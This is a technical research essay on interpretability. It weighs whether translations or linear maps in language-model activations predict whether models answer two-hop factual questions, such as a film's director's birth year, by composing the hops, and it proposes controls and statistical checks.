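Suppose researchers ask a model for the birth year of a book's author and train a linear map to swap the author in the model's activations. When they replace Boyne with Austen, the model's answer changes from 1971 to 1775. Success on authors left out of training would rule out a lookup table of names, but it wouldn't show that the model uses the author to find the year. The map might read the author from one direction in the activations and push the answer towards another year along a second, even if the model normally gets the year directly from the title.

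A harder test would use the same map, without further training, on prompts that ask for the country where a book's author was born. A connection between authors and years would be of little use there. If the map had found the model's representation of the author, the answer should change from Ireland to England. Khandelwal and Pavlick's swap between German and Spanish is a test of this kind, with the further advantage that it uses no trained map. Its weakness is that it moves a whole activation.

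The researchers should also try to train a map for a computation the model can't plausibly be doing, such as making the author control the birth year plus 3. If this works equally well, the original success is little evidence that the model uses the values in the map. As another control, they can train a map on a model with random weights, where any success must come from the map.

Even a swap that passes these tests shows only what the model does with an inserted author. To find out whether the model relies on the author in an ordinary run, researchers need to remove the directions the map uses and compare the effect with that of removing random directions. A large drop in accuracy on the book questions, with little effect on unrelated ones, would be good evidence for the compositional route. If accuracy didn't drop, the question would stay open, because the model might have compensated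 for the removal.

The study of months by Feucht and colleagues comes closest to meeting this standard, because it combined swaps, transfer to another task and removal.

For the film task, researchers could begin with a test that doesn't require training a map. They could take an activation from a prompt that asks where Alfred Hitchcock was born and insert it while the model processes a prompt that asks for the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*. Neither prompt's correct answer is 1899, the year Hitchcock was born. If the insertion made 1899 a much more likely output, the later layers would at least be able to turn a director into a birth year at that point in the run. Suppose instead that 1899 didn't become more likely at any layer or position, but the same activation did produce 1899 in a prompt that asks for the birth year of a named director. Then there would be evidence besides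 the logit lens that the model goes directly from *Cape Fear* to 1942.

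## Whether translations predict the route better than linear maps

Khandelwal and Pavlick, who first used linear maps to predict the route and now prefer translations, report results for both.

For each task, the fit of a translation or a linear map is the average similarity between its predicted answers and the right ones. The r² measures how strongly these fits correlate with the logit lens score across tasks, not how well either form reconstructs the answers. Suppose three tasks have logit lens scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If translations fit them at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the reconstructions are poor, but r² is 1 because the fit rises by 0.1 each time the score falls by 0.4. If linear maps fit the same tasks at 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, they reconstruct the answers much better in every task, but r² is only 0.25.

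So there is no conflict with Hernandez and colleagues, who found that a matrix reproduces a model's answers much more often than a translation does. They measured reconstruction, while the figures below are values of r²:

| Model | Translation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (3B) | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 (3B), instruction-tuned | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
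| OLMo 2 (13B) | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Translations do better in four models and tie in the fifth. Khandelwal and Pavlick describe the linear result as strong but less promising.

### Twelve tasks and a small gap

The estimates below are a rough check and don't come from their paper. A standard way to get a margin of error for a correlation r from n observations is to convert it with

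$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(r), \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}},$$

and then convert the two ends back. For Llama 3 (3B), n is 12. This gives a 95% interval for r² of about 0.19 to 0.89 for translations and 0.06 to 0.84 for linear maps.

These intervals overlap almost completely, but that doesn't settle the comparison, because both come from the same tasks and share much of their error. Whether the gap is significant depends on how closely the two fits agree. By Williams's test, which compares two correlations that have a variable in common, the gap between 0.65 and 0.52 would be significant at the 5% level only if the two fits had a correlation of about 0.98 across tasks. The gap in Llama 3 (8B) is much larger, so a correlation of about 0.84 would be enough if that model's results also cover twelve tasks.

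Llama 3 (8B) accounts for half of the total gap across the five models, and without it the average gap shrinks from 0.13 to 0.08. The models aren't independent tests, since they were all given the same kinds of task and one is a fine-tuned version of another. Even if they were independent, and translations were no better than linear maps, the same method would do better in all four models without a tie one time in eight.

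The similarity between tasks further increases the uncertainty. In the worst case, each of the five families of tasks counts as a single observation, and r² would have to exceed about 0.77 to be significant. Only more varied tasks can fix this, but leaving out one family at a time would show whether the result depends on any single family. Rohweder and colleagues ran a similar check on their correlation of 0.74 between what a subject's activation carries and how well a linear approximation works. When they left out each type of subject in turn, such as people or countries, the correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80.

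Which predictor does better also depends on the decoding tool. When Khandelwal and Pavlick use the token identity patchscope instead of the logit lens, r² is 0.30 for translations and 0.34 for linear maps. With twelve tasks, r² must be above about 0.33 to be significant, so the linear maps would narrowly reach significance while the translations would narrowly miss it. The difference of 0.04 is too small to favor linear maps, but the reversal makes it hard to argue that translations predict better in general.

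### A matrix from 100 examples

The linear maps may also do worse because they are harder to estimate. In Llama 3 (3B), the 100 examples for each task provide 307,200 values to fit. That is 100 times the 3,072 parameters in a translation, but only about 1/31 of the roughly 9.4 million parameters in a matrix.

Suppose vectors have two numbers, and the only example maps a title at (1, 0) to an answer at (3, 1). The first column of the matrix must then be (3, 1), but the second could be anything, so the example doesn't determine where a new title at (0, 1) goes. A common solution is to take the smallest matrix that fits the example, which sends the new title to (0, 0). Similarly, 100 titles cover at most 100 of the 3,072 directions in the model's embedding space. The smallest matrix maps any part of a new title's vector in the remaining directions to zero, even if the true relation between titles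 and answers is linear.

The comparison also depends on whether the linear fit includes a constant vector. If it does (y = Mx + b), translations are a special case of linear maps, so a least-squares linear fit can't do worse than a translation on the 100 examples. If translations still predict new answers better, the reason must be that they have fewer parameters to estimate. Without a constant, the matrix has to produce whatever the answers have in common from whatever the titles have in common.

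Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, had the same shortage of examples when they fitted single-hop relations. They used ridge regression, penalising large entries in the matrix but not in the constant vector. This predicted new answers better than the smallest matrix did, and the results varied less with the choice of examples. But when they ranked relations by how often the map's answer matched the model's, the two methods produced nearly identical rankings. This is some evidence against noisy matrices as the cause of the gap, because r² depends more on how tasks compare with each other than on how accurate each fit is.

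A fairer comparison would put both forms on one scale. Ridge regression normally pulls the matrix towards zero, but researchers could instead pull it towards the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged:

$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - (Mx_i + b) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert M - I \rVert^2.$$

A very large λ gives a translation, and a λ of zero gives an unrestricted linear map. Choosing the λ that best predicts new answers for each task would show how far the task departs from a translation, within the limits of the available examples. Repeating this with 200 or 500 examples, for tasks that have enough, would show whether the linear maps start to predict as well as the translations.

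### Answers that lie close together

Translations have a different weakness, since they can score well just because the answers resemble one another. The vector b depends only on the averages, so shuffling the answers among the titles wouldn't change it.

For example, two titles might be at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and in one task their answers might be years at (8, −1) and (8, 1). The translation is (7, 0), which sends each title exactly to the other title's year. Both predictions are wrong, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the right answer because the vectors for the two years point in nearly the same direction.

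In another task, the answers are words at (1, 4) and (1, −4). The translation is now (0, 0), so it leaves the titles where they are. Each title is much closer to its own word than to the other, so the translation picks the right answer both times, but the similarity is only 0.86. The years would fit a translation better than the words would by Khandelwal and Pavlick's measure.

More generally, if the vectors don't vary much in length, the score is approximately

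$$\frac{A + c}{\sqrt{(A + V_x)(A + V_y)}}.$$

A is the squared length of the average answer. $V_x$ is the average squared distance of the titles from their average, and $V_y$ is the same quantity for the answers. Only c depends on how titles are paired with answers. It is the average dot product between a title's difference from the average title and its answer's difference from the average answer. For the years, A is 64 and c is −1, so the pairing hardly matters. For the words, A is 1 and c is 4.

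The birth-year tasks may be closer to the first case, especially if the tokenizer splits years after the third digit, because ten answer vectors would then cover a century. Nobody has tested whether this explains the correlation with the route.

Shuffling the pairs would be a good control. In the examples above, scoring each title against the other title's answer gives 1.00 for the years and −0.51 for the words. The true pairing scores 0.03 lower for the years and 1.37 higher for the words. Khandelwal and Pavlick could compute both scores for each of their tasks. If the shuffled score predicted the route as well as the real one does, the correlation would come from how the titles and answers are spread out. If the difference between the two scores predicted the route, the relation between titles and answers would matter.

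*Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) introduced a control of this kind for Word2Vec. It measures how similar the offsets within a relation are, such as the offsets from countries to their capitals. It then shuffles the end words 50 times, avoiding the true pairs, and checks how well similarity separates the true offsets from the shuffled ones. In the example with years, the two true offsets are (7, −2) and (7, 2), with a similarity of 0.85. Shuffling the years makes both offsets (7, 0) and raises the similarity to 1, so the 0.85 is not evidence of a consistent relation.

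Linear maps with a constant vector can also benefit from clustered answers. Rohweder and colleagues point out that the constant vector dominates Hernandez and colleagues' approximation unless one scales up the part that depends on the subject. Without this scaling, the approximation gives much the same answer for every subject.

Lu and colleagues' results on made-up subjects may be related. They asked four language models about invented entities, such as which country "Tedoso Hall" is in. The models should have declined to answer, but one answer was the United States. Across fifteen relations, the models invented answers more often when the relation was more linear, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. One explanation is that a linear relation makes it easy to produce a plausible answer without knowledge of the subject. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may also favour common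 answers in some relations, and that their controls don't fully separate the two explanations.

Some evidence also suggests that clustering matters less than it might seem to. Lu and colleagues' measure of linearity is based on cosine similarity, like Khandelwal and Pavlick's, but it subtracts how similar the subject and answer were before the map was applied. Across 28 relations, it correlated at 0.86 to 0.90 with how often the map and the model gave the same first token. So a measure based on cosine similarity can rank single-hop relations in roughly the right order. Rohweder and colleagues also checked whether repeated answers explained their correlation. The average number of subjects per answer ranged from 1 to 189, but adjusting for it raised the correlation slightly, from 0.74 to 0.76. Neither study tested translations of whole two-hop tasks from the embeddings.

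The logit lens could add to the problem because, like the translation score, it uses the unembeddings. Once the residual stream points towards years, hundreds of number tokens might rank above "Martin", which would hide the director of *Cape Fear* even if the model represented him. Tasks with clustered answers would then have both a good translation fit and a low logit lens score, whichever route the model took. The logit lens score uses the best reading from any layer or position, so this could matter only if years dominated the readings wherever the director was represented. In a patchscope, the remaining layers process the vector before it reaches the unembedding, which might weaken this effect. That would be consistent with the drop in r² for translations from 0.65 to 0.30, though the patchscope may simply be noisier.

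### Fits for the separate hops

Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted linear maps, as well as translations, to the separate hops in Llama 3 (3B). The table gives the r² between each fit and the logit lens score for the whole task:

| Relation fitted | Translation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| First hop | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Second hop | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Whichever hop fits better | 0.31 | 0.20 |
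| Whichever hop fits worse | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Like translations, linear maps for the second hop predict the route much better than those for the first. This again suggests that much of the correlation comes from the answers. A translation for the second hop alone predicts the route about as well as a linear map for the whole task (0.51 and 0.52).

The last row shows that the worse of the two hops' fits predicts the route poorly, with an r² of at most 0.09. This fit would be a good predictor if models worked in steps when both hops had a simple geometry, since each hop would then be easy to carry out and one poor fit would be enough to prevent it. The results don't support that explanation, though the measure may be too crude to detect such an effect.

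### Compound words

With more data, a matrix can do better than addition. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tried to predict the vector for a compound word, such as "bookstore", from the vectors for its parts. They compared six methods on embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector. The simplest method adds the two vectors and has nothing to fit. Ridge regression did best overall:

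| Embedding model | Similarity, addition | Similarity, ridge | Separation, addition | Separation, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.829 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.819 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.289 | 0.501 |

Similarity is the average cosine between the predicted vector and the real one. Separation compares these cosines with those between random pairs of compounds, such as "hamstring" and "turtleneck". It is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap.

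BERT's results show why cosine similarity needs a baseline. BERT has the highest similarities in the table but by far the lowest separation, because even unrelated compounds have similar vectors in it. Nagar and colleagues conclude that BERT's vectors combine much worse than those of the newer models, although the similarities alone would suggest that they combine best. Khandelwal and Pavlick's translation score is also an average cosine similarity, so it could mislead in the same way.

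For the three newer models, ridge regression reaches an average similarity of 0.868 and addition 0.772. Nagar and colleagues had 8,956 compounds, and the two word vectors together have 1,536 numbers in Google's model and 6,144 in OpenAI's, so there are enough examples to estimate a matrix. Ordinary linear regression gave very similar results, which suggests that the ridge penalty had little effect. For two-hop tasks, Khandelwal and Pavlick had 100 examples for vectors of 3,072 numbers, so a linear map was much less likely to work there than with compounds.

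The comparison is limited. Adding "book" and "store" combines two inputs that both change from one compound to the next, while a translation adds the same vector to every title. Nagar and colleagues also measured reconstruction, and a form that reconstructs vectors better does not necessarily predict the route better.

### Embeddings, layers or both

Khandelwal and Pavlick leave open which of the two forms, if either, models compute in their layers. A relation between the input and output vectors doesn't settle this. The residual stream at the last token of the prompt begins with that token's embedding, not with the title's vector. For the model to carry out the translation literally, attention would have to bring an average of the title's embeddings to the last token, where later layers would add b.

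*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes transformers whose embeddings store facts and whose layers retrieve them. The transformers are trained to recall several attributes of each subject. When the subject embeddings can change during training and the model has enough capacity, each embedding comes to hold its subject's attributes as a sum. With invented numbers, an author's embedding might be (3, 5), the sum of (3, 0) for a birth year and (0, 5) for a country. One matrix reads the year from this sum and another reads the country. An MLP works as a general selector for the attribute the question asks for, instead of memorising each question and answer.

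In these models, the embeddings already relate subjects to attributes by a linear map, but the model still needs its MLP to choose the right attribute. An ordinary language model can't store the facts about *Cape Fear* this way because the title has no embedding of its own, so the model's early layers have to add those facts. Single-token inputs, such as many common words and small numbers, could have more of this structure in their embeddings.

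Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose a structure in which translations and linear maps both follow from the same code. They start from tensor product representations, an older idea for storing structured information in a vector. Each item is a filler, such as "actor", in a role, such as the subject of a sentence. The representation multiplies each filler's vector by its role's vector and adds up the results:

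$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\left(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\right) + b.$$

Here vec turns the resulting table of numbers into a single vector, and W and b fit it to the network's activations. For "the actor will see the chef", let "actor" be (2, 1), "chef" be (1, 3), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

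The subject is in the first column and the object in the second. Multiplying the table by (1, 0) gives the subject, and this linear map works for every sentence. If "actor" is (2, 1) and "linguist" is (0, 4), replacing the actor with the linguist as subject always adds (−2, 3) to the first column, whoever the object is, so the replacement is a translation. Which description is right therefore depends on whether one is reading a filler or swapping it for another.

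Zhang and McCoy tested this on small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of numbers. On average, their approximations accounted for 94% of the variation in the networks' states. When they replaced a network's state with the approximation, the network still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. For sentences like the one above, the approximations accounted for more than 90% of the variation in three embedding models and more than 60% in three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters.

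Linear probes could also be calculated directly from the approximations, and these were largely as accurate as trained probes. For some positions in the number sequences, both kinds of probe did badly, even though the networks could still use the approximations to produce the right numbers. This is further evidence that a network can use information that a linear probe can't fully recover.

The sentences all had the same form, Zhang and McCoy chose the roles by hand, and every filler was a word in the sentence. In the film task, however, Scorsese isn't in the prompt, so the model would have to recall him before it could assign him a role such as "director". If it did, one linear map could recover his identity from the activations, and another could map his representation to his birth year. Shalev and colleagues found something like this second map when they predicted the scores of answers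 from those of countries. The compositional route could therefore consist of two nearly linear steps.

If a model instead went directly from film to year by adding a fixed vector, researchers should be able to find that vector. They could record what each layer adds to the residual stream at the end of the prompt for many films, as Merullo and colleagues did for countries and capitals. If the model used a translation, some layers would add nearly the same vector for every film, and inserting that vector into other prompts should turn titles into years. If the additions differed between films and a matrix could predict the differences from the titles' embeddings, a linear map would describe the model better. If the additions depended on the film only through its director, the model would be working in steps, from film to director to year.

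Researchers would have to change the geometry to find out whether it influences the route. They could train small transformers on an invented world and keep the embeddings fixed. In one version, they would arrange the embeddings so that a single translation leads from each title to its answer, and in the other they would shuffle the answers' vectors. The facts, their frequency and the overall spread of the vectors would be the same in both. If only the models with shuffled vectors computed the intermediate value, that would be good evidence that the translation itself influences the route.
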